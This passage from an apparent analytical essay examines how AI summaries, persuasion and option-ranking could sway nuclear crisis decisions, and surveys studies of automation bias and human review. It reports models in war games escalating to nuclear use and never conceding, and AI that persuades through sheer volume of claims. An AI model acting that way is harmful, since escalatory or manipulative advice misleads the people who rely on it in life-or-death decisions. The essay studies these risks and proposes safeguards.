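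*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with an AI assistant shift from recalling their own ideas to judging and extending the assistant's. An analyst who starts from a model's draft might check each sentence carefully but never think of an explanation the draft omits. This is a reason to have analysts write down their main judgment before they see a draft. Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed the effect of a biased tool, but they did not establish that ordinary drafting tools sway writers in any particular direction.

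### The spoken briefing and the questions that follow

Speakers signal doubt with pauses or remarks such as "I'm not sure about this one". If staff record a discussion and have a model summarise it, the summary may omit these signals. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compressing transcripts of Japanese medical videos tended to remove conversational expressions of uncertainty, while formal ones rose slightly. The record of a hesitant discussion can therefore look like a measured official view.

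After the briefing, an official may question an AI assistant directly. The most extensive evidence on persuasion in such conversations comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study first released in June 2026 by researchers at the University of Oxford, two other universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. The study included four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again.

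The models moved opinions further than every group of humans did, by 8.2 points over ordinary people, 4.6 over elite debaters and 5.9 over professional canvassers. In a separate test, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the model to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

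The advantage might largely disappear in a thirty-second briefing, which resembles the restricted version of the experiment. An official who questions a chatbot for fifteen minutes is closer to the unrestricted version. The researchers also told the models to persuade, which a staff would not normally do. But an assistant without that instruction could still produce a long list of claims on one side of a question, and the official might mistake the number of claims for the strength of the evidence. This could happen even if the assistant, unlike models in simulated crises, never recommended an action.

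Among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the models' effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would matter for a war plan under review for a year, but it offers little protection in a crisis that lasts a day.

### From the public to trained staffs

None of these experiments tested intelligence officers or nuclear commanders. Most participants were members of the public who had little at stake, could not consult colleagues and often had no special knowledge of the subject. The elite debaters were there to persuade others, so their performance is weak evidence of how easily experts change their minds.

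Knowing more about an issue seems to reduce the models' persuasive advantage over humans. In the persuasion study, that advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But well-informed members of the public are not specialists, so the figures cannot show how small the advantage would be among trained officers.

Officers have other protections. US intelligence analysts receive yearly training in the analytic standards, and many readers of their work should notice that "cannot rule out" is vaguer than "unlikely". Officers can also call the author and compare several agencies' views. However, they may have less time than the participants did, and a summary is useful to them because it saves them from reading everything behind it. Training can help them question a vague word, but it cannot supply a report that the model left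 out.

The studies of model summaries apply more directly, because they measured changes in the text, which don't depend on who reads it. But intelligence reports differ from hospital notes and scientific papers, and an agency could tune a model to keep the standard terms. The effect on decisions is much less certain. Du and colleagues did not test whether the altered wording changed what doctors did, and a similar test would be needed to show that it changes what a commander does.

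### Coverage, overload and the tools on offer

The main argument for machine summaries is that staff cannot read everything. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI systems, describes machine processing of intelligence as increasingly unavoidable because satellites, drones and other sensors collect so much data. When nobody opens a report, its qualifiers go unread along with the rest of its contents.

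The medical results give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose an officer has time to read either eight of the forty overnight reports in full or summaries of all forty, and each report contains the same number of findings. The full reports would give the officer 20% of the findings, all with their original certainty. At the rates Du and colleagues measured, the summaries would give about half of the findings, but only about 23% with the right level of certainty. The cautious prompt would raise that 23% to between 33% and 42%.

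In this example, summaries let the officer learn about far more findings, but with ordinary prompting, the officer can weigh almost no more of them correctly. Summaries would therefore work best for choosing which reports to read in full. An officer who acts on summaries alone loses much of the benefit.

Models can also make a report easier to understand. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants chose model-edited research abstracts 45% of the time, compared with 27–28% each for abstracts written by humans alone or models alone. The study measured preference, and a clear paragraph can still be wrong. But clearer writing can help a commander understand a careful assessment instead of giving up on it.

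Several safeguards would take little effort. Staff could copy the analyst's sentences on likelihood and confidence word for word and use the model to shorten only the rest. Because ODNI's terms are fixed, simple software could also flag a draft that changes "unlikely" to "possible" or omits a confidence level. The software would be less able to detect points presented in a misleading order or a missing alternative, so a person would still have to compare the draft with the original.

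The US military already offers its staff general tools of this kind. The Air Force introduced an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, in 2024. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website meant for unclassified work that gives military and civilian personnel access to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. Wood and colleagues note that companies advertise language models to armed forces for writing briefings and draft reports, though this does not show that any command relies on them.

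The public record does not show anyone using GenAI.mil or a similar tool to prepare a nuclear briefing. But staff who work on nuclear matters may have access to such tools for routine tasks, and an analyst who reads an unclassified, AI-written summary of foreign news in the morning could draw on it in a classified assessment later that day.

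## The framing of options and the pressure of time

After the briefing, a president chooses from a list of possible responses. Planners prepare such lists in advance, and advisers shorten them for the occasion. An AI system that helps shorten the list can change the decision without recommending anything, by leaving out some options, ordering the rest and predicting the consequences of each. A president who has ten minutes to decide, rather than weeks, may have to choose from the list without asking what else is possible.

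### Six options cut to three

In the invented crisis over nine missile launchers, a radar has now detected the ambiguous track, and the planning staff has six responses ready. The staff asks a model to pick the three that would destroy the most launchers.

| Response | Launchers destroyed | Deaths caused by the response | On the president's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a second sensor | 0 | 0 | No |
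| Call the rival's leader | 0 | 0 | No |
| Disperse the bombers | 0 | 0 | No |
| Conventional missile strike | 4 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Nuclear strike on the launchers | 8 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Nuclear strike on the launchers and command centres | 9 | 2 million | Yes |

Even if all these estimates are right, the three peaceful responses scored zero on the only measure that counted, so the president's list contains just the three attacks. The smaller nuclear strike now looks like the middle option, although it was the second most destructive of the original six.

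A spreadsheet given the same instruction would have produced the same list, so most of the influence here belongs to the officer who chose the measure. The model would have had more influence if the officer had asked for "the three best responses" and let it choose the measure. Then perhaps nobody on the staff would have known why the peaceful responses were missing.

### How a list changes a choice

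A president can always refuse every option on the list, but may not think of it. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, tested this in a survey described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people chose not to launch when the list included that option than when it contained only strikes with different death tolls. According to Weiner, the people who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) connects similar behaviour with a habit the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is". People build the best story they can from the information in front of them and neglect the rest.

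Adding an option can also change a choice. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by the psychologist Paul Slovic and four colleagues, reports survey experiments with 2,957 American adults. Participants read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States would probably win, and chose between continuing it and ending it sooner with a nuclear strike. In one version the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and in the other 2 million. Later, all participants chose again, this time between the ground war and both strikes. According to Scientific American, more people chose the 100,000-death strike when the larger one was also an option.

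People with fixed preferences would not respond to a worse option in this way. For them, adding an option *z* to a list can take supporters away from *x* but cannot give it new ones:

P(*x* | {*x*, *y*, *z*}) ≤ P(*x* | {*x*, *y*}).

Marketers exploit violations of this rule, known as the decoy effect, by placing a poor offer beside the one they want to sell. The survey provides only partial evidence of the effect. Participants who had first seen only the 2-million-death strike may have switched to the smaller one because it was less deadly, which requires no decoy. Clearer evidence would be people rejecting the 100,000-death strike, then accepting it after the larger one was added. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* concludes that such people may come to see the smaller strike as a "lesser evil".

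The default is whatever happens if nobody chooses. In August 1945, American forces planned to use a third atomic bomb against Japan on 19 August. According to *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), President Truman learned of the plan and told military leaders to use no further atomic weapon without his explicit approval. His order changed the default from carrying out the attack to withholding it. Planning software can set a weaker default by marking one response as "recommended" or placing it first. Later judgements then tend to stay close to that starting point, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

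Whether the list counts lives saved or lives lost can matter too. Prospect theory, a standard psychological model of risky choice, holds that each additional life carries less weight as the total grows. A simple version gives *n* lives saved a value of √*n* and *n* lives lost −√*n*. Suppose 9,000 soldiers are in danger. Plan X would certainly save 3,000, and plan Y has a one-in-three chance of saving all 9,000 and otherwise saves none.

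| Wording | Value of plan X | Value of plan Y | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √3,000 ≈ 55 | ⅓ × √9,000 ≈ 32 | X |
| Lives lost | −√6,000 ≈ −77 | −⅔ × √9,000 ≈ −63 | Y |

Both rows describe the same two plans, but the wording of the second row makes the gamble more appealing. In a nuclear crisis, the gamble might be a first strike that could save everyone on one's own side.

The same model predicts that saving 8,000 lives is worth more when the expected losses are smaller. Reducing losses from 8,000 to zero is worth √8,000 ≈ 89, while reducing them from 20,000 to 12,000 is worth √20,000 − √12,000 ≈ 32. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* tested these two cases and found more support for a strike that cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero. A planning system could therefore make the same strike more attractive by showing that it would prevent all the expected losses at one base,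 rather than some of the losses across the whole region.

The choice of which consequences to list also affects support for a strike. Support rose with the number of American soldiers a strike would save, and was still significant when the projected loss was only 100. It fell when the scenario omitted troop losses and listed political tension and public opposition as the consequences of continuing the war. Adding a column headed "own casualties" can therefore increase support for a strike without changing any facts about the war.

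The participants were members of the public who answered online, and they knew that nobody would die. Daniel Post, who co-wrote the study and is a former nuclear strike adviser at US Strategic Command, thinks the effects also apply to presidents because they have the same kind of mind as the participants. Unlike the participants, a president has advisers who can object to the list, but advisers who see only the shortened list can miss the same options.

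### How models choose among nuclear options

Language models can also write or rank the options, so researchers have tested which options the models tend to choose. Two studies from 2024 tested models that newer ones have since replaced. Rivera and colleagues ran war games among imaginary nations and found that most models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a game about a US-China conflict.

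*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that stressed the danger or suggested a nuclear strike. They ran each of the 9,514 resulting prompts five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers.

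In the escalation scenarios, each model chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear force. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and almost all of these were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear force, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose it most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Gemini also chose no escalation more often than any other model, at 58%, so neither "cautious" nor "aggressive" describes it well.

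The models' answers depended more on which country was deciding than on the added sentences. Averaged across the models, the nuclear options made up 31% of answers when North Korea was deciding and about 10% when the United States was. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 4 points for two other models. The other five showed no significant change. Some differences between countries may reflect their real nuclear policies, so they are not necessarily errors.

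The answers also varied when nothing in the scenario changed. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Suppose that a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs on a certain question. If five offices each ask it once, the chance that at least one receives that recommendation is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

An officer who already favours making a threat could also repeat the question until the model recommends it, then present that answer as independent support. A record of every run would expose this.

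The researchers shuffled the answers each time to measure the effect of order. The effect was small in the escalation scenarios, but in the arms control scenarios, which offered only two answers, Llama 4 Maverick chose the second one 65% of the time. A staff that asks a model to choose between two plans should therefore ask again with their order reversed.

The fixed list limited the models as well. In a smaller test, Jensen and colleagues added a "None of the above" option and let the models propose something else. The models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, often by combining listed options or attaching conditions to them. They made 40 proposals across all four subjects in the benchmark, and both reviewers judged 12 of these to be different from the model's usual answer. Eight of those 12 moved towards restraint or cooperation, and four towards more force. This suggests that a model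 could sometimes add to a president's list if its instructions allowed new options.

### Models that play the leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

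At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule raised a lesser nuclear action to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have caused part of the difference. To isolate the deadline's effect, a researcher would need to run the same crisis with and without one.

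The 95% figure seems to contradict the benchmark, in which nuclear use accounted for less than 2% of answers. Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. The average game contained about 31 decisions, and a single nuclear strike by either side was enough to count the whole game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one strike would be

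1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

Reaching 95% would require a chance of about 9% per decision, so the counting method does not explain everything. The models in Payne's games were trying to win and were sometimes told that the opportunity might not come again. They could also choose among several grades of nuclear action, which may have made the lower ones seem moderate. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the results of a war game depend on what its designers want to test. For example, a game about restoring peace after a nuclear strike has to include a strike.

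### From a model's answer to a leader's choice

None of these results shows that a leader would follow the advice. To estimate that effect, researchers would need two numbers: how often a model recommends an action, *r*, and how much its recommendation raises the probability that the leader takes it, *u*. In the simplest case,

added probability = *r* × *u*.

The benchmark measures something close to *r*. The model that chose nuclear options most often did so in 23% of answers, and the least inclined did so in 8%. If each recommendation raised a leader's probability of making a nuclear threat by 10 percentage points, replacing one model with the other would change that probability by

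(0.23 − 0.08) × 10 = 1.5 percentage points.

If leaders ignored the models, the models' advice would not change their decisions. Jensen and colleagues did not test people with AI advice, and they call for research on whether the models' tendencies alter decisions in more realistic settings. They also had no human answers for comparison, so their results cannot show whether the models' answers are more or less warlike than a human staff's would be.

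European Leadership Network (2026), a workshop report, describes a prototype simulation of nuclear decision-making that gave participants uncertain information and AI inputs. This is closer to the needed test because people make the choices. Measuring *u* would also require a comparison group that faced the same crisis without the AI, or with different advice from it.

The simple formula leaves out the effect of pruning. A model that recommends nothing has an *r* of zero, yet it can still remove the response the president would have chosen. A fuller test would give the six-option list to one group and the three-option list to a similar group, then compare their decisions.

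### The time budget

An intercontinental missile typically takes just under 30 minutes from launch to impact. A missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. For a short flight, a rough formula from school physics gives the time as

*T* = √(2*R* / *g*),

where *R* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A distance of 2,000 km gives about 11 minutes. The formula ignores the curvature of the Earth and the time the rocket motor burns, and a lower, faster path would take less time.

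A president who wants to launch land-based missiles before enemy warheads arrive has only part of this time, because the warning chain before the decision and the execution of the order after it use up the rest. The time to decide is therefore

flight time − detection − assessment − briefing − execution.

With invented but plausible values for a 28-minute flight, this might be

28 − 2 − 4 − 5 − 7 = 10 minutes.

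If the assessment took eight minutes, as it did at NORAD in November 1979, the president would have six minutes to decide instead of ten. The calculation that gives ten minutes gives minus seven for a submarine missile with an 11-minute flight time, so the president could not launch in time even by deciding instantly.

Public figures for the time left to decide are in the same range, but they are not measurements of current procedure. The host of ChinaTalk speaks of presidents having five minutes to decide. *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation by Weiner and the researcher Moritz Kütt, gives its players 15 minutes, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. The figures could differ because of the missile's flight time or because of when the clock starts.

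The deadline also depends on policy. A president who is willing to wait for the warheads to land, and then retaliate with surviving submarines, does not have to decide within the flight time. The shortest deadlines therefore apply only to a decision to launch on warning.

### Whether AI gives leaders more time

Vaddi told ChinaTalk that AI might detect an attack sooner and combine intelligence faster, which could give a president more time to make a prudent decision. It could also track which targets other weapons have already destroyed. Faster detection and analysis could help while a missile is in flight, but tracking destroyed targets would matter mostly after a nuclear war had begun.

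Amoroso and colleagues call the extra time that AI would provide in early warning an "illusion." Officers would need to check the model's report for false alarms, including mistakes that a person would easily avoid, and its opaque reasoning could slow them down. If the software saves three minutes but checking its output takes five, the president has two minutes less to decide.

This argument needs a comparison with present practice, because officers already check their warnings. The relevant figure is

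time gained = processing time saved − *additional* checking time.

If AI saves three minutes elsewhere but lengthens checking from five minutes to six, the president still gains two minutes. Checking might take only slightly longer where officers can compare the AI's result with unfiltered sensor indications, and much longer where the model's output is all they have. Amoroso and colleagues offer an argument but no measurements, so the net effect on the president's time remains unknown.

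Faster software cannot remove every delay. A radar still cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, and officers still have to reach the president. In the invented budget, AI that made assessment instant would save at most four minutes. It could save far more in a slow crisis, when staff spend days gathering and comparing reports.

Organisations can also use the time saved to make more decisions. Amoroso and colleagues cite investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call into the Israeli military's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources said that output rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that officers felt pressure to keep up with the machine. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. A missile warning centre has no comparable quota of attacks to approve, so its commanders have less reason to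 fill the saved time with more decisions. But a planning staff could use that time to produce more options, leaving less time to examine each.

### What rivals expect of each other

When one state saves time, its rival can come to think it has less time itself. Suppose state A takes 20 minutes to assess a crisis and order a launch. It buys software that cuts eight minutes from the process, but it gives its president those eight minutes to deliberate, so the total is still 20. State B learns about the software but not how A uses the time, so, to be safe, it assumes A could now launch in 12 minutes. If B fears a first strike, it may raise its alert level sooner or let its commanders act with less consultation.

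AI can therefore give A's president more time while B's leaders believe that they have less. That belief depends on what B's leaders know and how much they fear A, and faster analysis by A should matter less to them if B could retaliate after an attack. Once a missile is in flight, its arrival time sets the deadline, regardless of what either side believes about software.

The evidence for the second claim is mainly theoretical. Payne cites James Johnson's 2023 argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals that nuclear stability depends on. This explains how the danger could arise, but it doesn't show that any state has shortened its procedures because a rival adopted AI. State A could reassure B by announcing a minimum time for deliberation, though B would find it hard to verify.

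### Advice under a deadline

Time pressure can make people rely more on a machine because checking its advice takes effort. Amoroso and colleagues base this expectation on the distinction between fast, automatic judgement and slow, analytical judgement. Under a tight deadline, people often accept their fast judgement before they have finished the slower analysis. An AI's list of options is immediately visible, whereas coming up with an alternative requires thought. Amoroso and colleagues also note that researchers have studied automation bias in aviation and other time-critical work, but these studies do not show how a president would treat advice about nuclear war.

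A deadline could also make a leader ignore the AI system. If checking an alarm takes six minutes and only four remain, the leader must accept or reject it without checking. A leader who trusts the system may accept the alarm, while one who remembers earlier false alarms may reject it. Time pressure would make leaders' decisions differ more, but their average reliance on AI might barely change.

*The Nuclear Biscuit* combines a deadline with a narrow list of options. Salisbury CND's *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* describes a voice warning the player that the country will lose all its land-based missiles if the clock reaches zero. The player then receives three recommended attacks, the least deadly of which would cause 5 to 15 million casualties. The warning presents delay as a loss, and none of the recommendations is to wait.

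Weiner and Kütt observed Princeton students and Washington policy professionals in the simulation in late 2021. According to a summary by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the results cast doubt on whether a president facing an incoming strike would decide as rationally as US policy assumes. The players faced the alarm, a narrow list of options, enormous stakes and time pressure all at once, so their behaviour cannot be attributed to time pressure alone. The simulation also concerns military advice in general, not advice from AI.

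Changing the list of options could help whether or not an AI prepared it. Weiner wants the option not to launch to receive the same visual and spoken emphasis as the strikes. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, would also put "pause and verify" and credible non-nuclear responses on the same page. They recommend checklists, independent challenges and deliberate delays to encourage slower reasoning. But a three-minute checklist would take up almost a third of the invented ten-minute budget. Staff could do much of this work in peacetime by comparing the full list with the model's shorter one and recording the reason for each omission.

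## Whether human review stops AI influence or hides its origin

Official promises of human control and most safeguards for advisory AI rely on a person checking the AI's output before anyone acts on it. People disagree about what that check achieves.

Defenders of advisory AI argue that a responsible person who can refuse its advice separates the machine from the decision. An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, argues that AI tools do not change the Israeli military's basic principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. AFCEA, an American association for military communications, quotes a similar defence of Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends targets, as a tool for "commanders who may choose to disregard the recommendations". On this view, a program is another adviser to commanders, who have always acted on advice they could not fully check.

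Critics reply that people can come to treat an AI-derived judgement as a human one because a person passed it on, and so lose their reason to doubt it. This process is called *laundering*. In the invented crisis over nine missile launchers, an analyst copies the program's line "consistent with dispersal before launch" into her own assessment. If the commander knew that a program had written it, he might ask how the program could tell dispersal from an exercise, but he does not ask because he sees only the name of an analyst he trusts.

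Both arguments can be right, because having the power to refuse is different from knowing when to use it. A president who refuses to authorise a strike stops it, whatever a machine recommended. But that power protects against a machine's mistake only if somebody suspects there is one.

### What a signature is worth

A reviewer's approval is evidence that an output is right only if the reviewer approves right outputs more often than wrong ones. Its strength is a likelihood ratio:

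*L*(signature) = P(approves | output right) / P(approves | output wrong).

Suppose 60% of a machine's findings are right. A careful analyst approves 95% of the right findings and 20% of the wrong ones. She is 4.75 times as likely to approve a right finding as a wrong one, so her approval raises the probability that a finding is right from 60% to 88%. A hurried analyst approves 99% of the right findings and 97% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.02, so his approval leaves that probability at about 60%.

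The two signed documents look the same, so a commander who assumes careful review will treat the hurried analyst's findings as 88% reliable. Laundering has made them seem 28 percentage points more reliable than they are. Formal security models use the term "endorsement" for a deliberate step that raises information to a higher trust level, but the term applies whether or not anyone had a good reason to take that step.

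Rejecting findings often does not make a reviewer useful either. An analyst who rejects half of all findings regardless of their quality has a ratio of 1. Good review therefore requires avoiding both automation bias and its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

### How far advice moves a person

In many experiments on advice, a person gives a first estimate, receives an estimate from someone else or from an algorithm, and then gives a final estimate. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) describes the most common measure of the result:

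weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose an officer first puts the chance of an attack at 10%. The machine's estimate is 80%, and the officer settles on 45%. The weight is

(45 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 35 / 70 = 0.5.

A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted it completely. A high weight is not necessarily a mistake, since 0.5 is the best weight on average if the officer and the machine are equally accurate and their errors are independent. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people tend to weight their own opinion more heavily than an adviser's, which would put the typical weight below 0.5. This may be because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's.

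The measure can also miss influence. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, people were much more likely to keep their first opinion when the advice was close to it, but the close advice made them more confident. By this measure, an officer who starts at 10%, reads a machine estimate of 12% and stays at 10% has given the advice no weight. The officer may still report the judgement with high rather than moderate confidence, and a commander may act on the difference.

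A larger problem arises if AI has already shaped the first estimate. Suppose the officer would have said 10% without any AI, but a machine-written summary raised this to 45%. The officer then sees the machine's estimate of 80% and settles on 62.5%. The measured weight is still 0.5, because the officer moved halfway from 45% to 80%. But measured from the original 10%, the officer moved three-quarters of the way to 80%. A first estimate is a fair starting point only if the person made it before any contact with the machine's work.

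### Experiments in which people follow wrong advice

The experiment closest to a nuclear warning comes from an undergraduate thesis, in which 113 people worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, participants saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw what they believed was an AI system's assessment of the same indicators. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

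In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike. Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% struck. The rate was 8.8% among people without AI and 9.1% among those whose AI had made an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis.

These percentages fit 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, so a few different choices would have changed the result considerably. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so it is unclear whether people trusted the AI because it was a machine or because it had a good record as an adviser. But participants had all the information the AI had, and this did not protect nearly a third of them from a bad recommendation.

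The results also suggest that a reliable tool can make its users worse reviewers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review of earlier research that likewise found people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A crew in a missile warning centre could work with good software for years before the software made its first serious mistake.

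Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

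People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time after receiving AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity may increase reliance on AI before further experience reduces it. These rates include changes towards both right and wrong answers, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

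In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. The civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These figures understate the risk because they include trials in which the advice was correct. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the probability of following it was 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets.

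The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, 8.5% of the time compared with 4.6% for an adviser still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. They were better than the civilians at the task, but the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Training may explain the gap, though the experiment could not show this. The experiment tested only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and could not test errors of omission, in which they miss a danger because the machine does not flag it.

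### Experiments in which people distrust the machine

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates how often they distrusted the algorithm. For the cadets, the analysis used 516 trials. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, the total number of easy rounds with AI advice would be

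236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519.

The near match suggests that the 45% includes rounds in which correct advice confirmed a cadet's first answer, so the cadet had no reason to change it. The researchers caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the algorithm.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, provides stronger evidence of aversion. It tested a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract quoted by the security writer Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

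Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes his own experiment, which is almost certainly the same study because the results are so similar. His participants were more willing to approve strikes when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when a decision support system did. More detailed information removed the difference. He found no automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

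The Israeli result weakens the claim that soldiers automatically defer to machines, but it strengthens the argument about laundering. If commanders are more cautious about a machine's recommendation, an officer who passes it on as his own work removes that caution. This could improve a decision if the machine was right and the commander's distrust would have been unjustified, but it would also make the commander less cautious when the machine was wrong.

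Horowitz and Kahn found that people followed a human analyst more often than an algorithm when both were described as well tested, but followed the algorithm more often when both were described as still in training. Passing machine advice through a person may therefore increase its influence most when that person has a good reputation.

Officers can also trust a system more simply because a human shares control of it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems used by the Army in a large war. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. He varied control and precision independently, so a higher stated precision cannot explain the difference. Raising precision from the lowest to the highest level increased trust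 by 0.11, slightly more than sharing control with a human did.

The officers may have been right to expect a human to prevent some mistakes. But their ratings did not depend on whether that human had the time or evidence to do so, because the scenarios omitted this information. The study also measured trust in weapons and other battlefield systems, not whether officers would follow advice during a nuclear crisis.

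### Petrov, the Patriot crews and the Vincennes

In September 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide whether to report an attack. By most accounts, which rely heavily on what he said years later, the computer first showed one launch and then four more, and ground radars confirmed none of them.

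Petrov doubted the alarm for reasons that did not come from the computer. According to Messmer, he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and he knew that the warning system was new and relatively untested. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. His superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol.

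If he was right about the size of an American attack, the small number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose only 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of false alarms would show so few. The small number then has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, which divides the odds of an attack by 50. But this reasoning could have failed if the United States had chosen a very small first strike. It also would not have helped against NORAD's false alarm of 1979, which showed a massive Soviet attack.

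The lack of radar confirmation meant little at first, since radars detect missiles later than satellites do, but it became more informative with time. If the rules had required Petrov to decide at once, he would have lost much of the value of that check.

Messmer writes that Petrov saved the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation. He may have, but nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. They might also have wondered why an attack would involve only five missiles. But the report would have come from an officer who knew the system, and his approval could have made the computer's mistake harder to doubt.

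In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles. Messmer notes that human operators were in the loop. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

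The Patriot crews were in a much weaker position than Petrov. The equipment that should have identified friendly aircraft was part of what failed, and anyone facing an apparent missile attack has very little time to look for other evidence. Petrov had reason to distrust his new system, while the Patriot crews' organisation treated the machine's settings as the normal choice. In both cases a human had to act before the warning or weapon went further.

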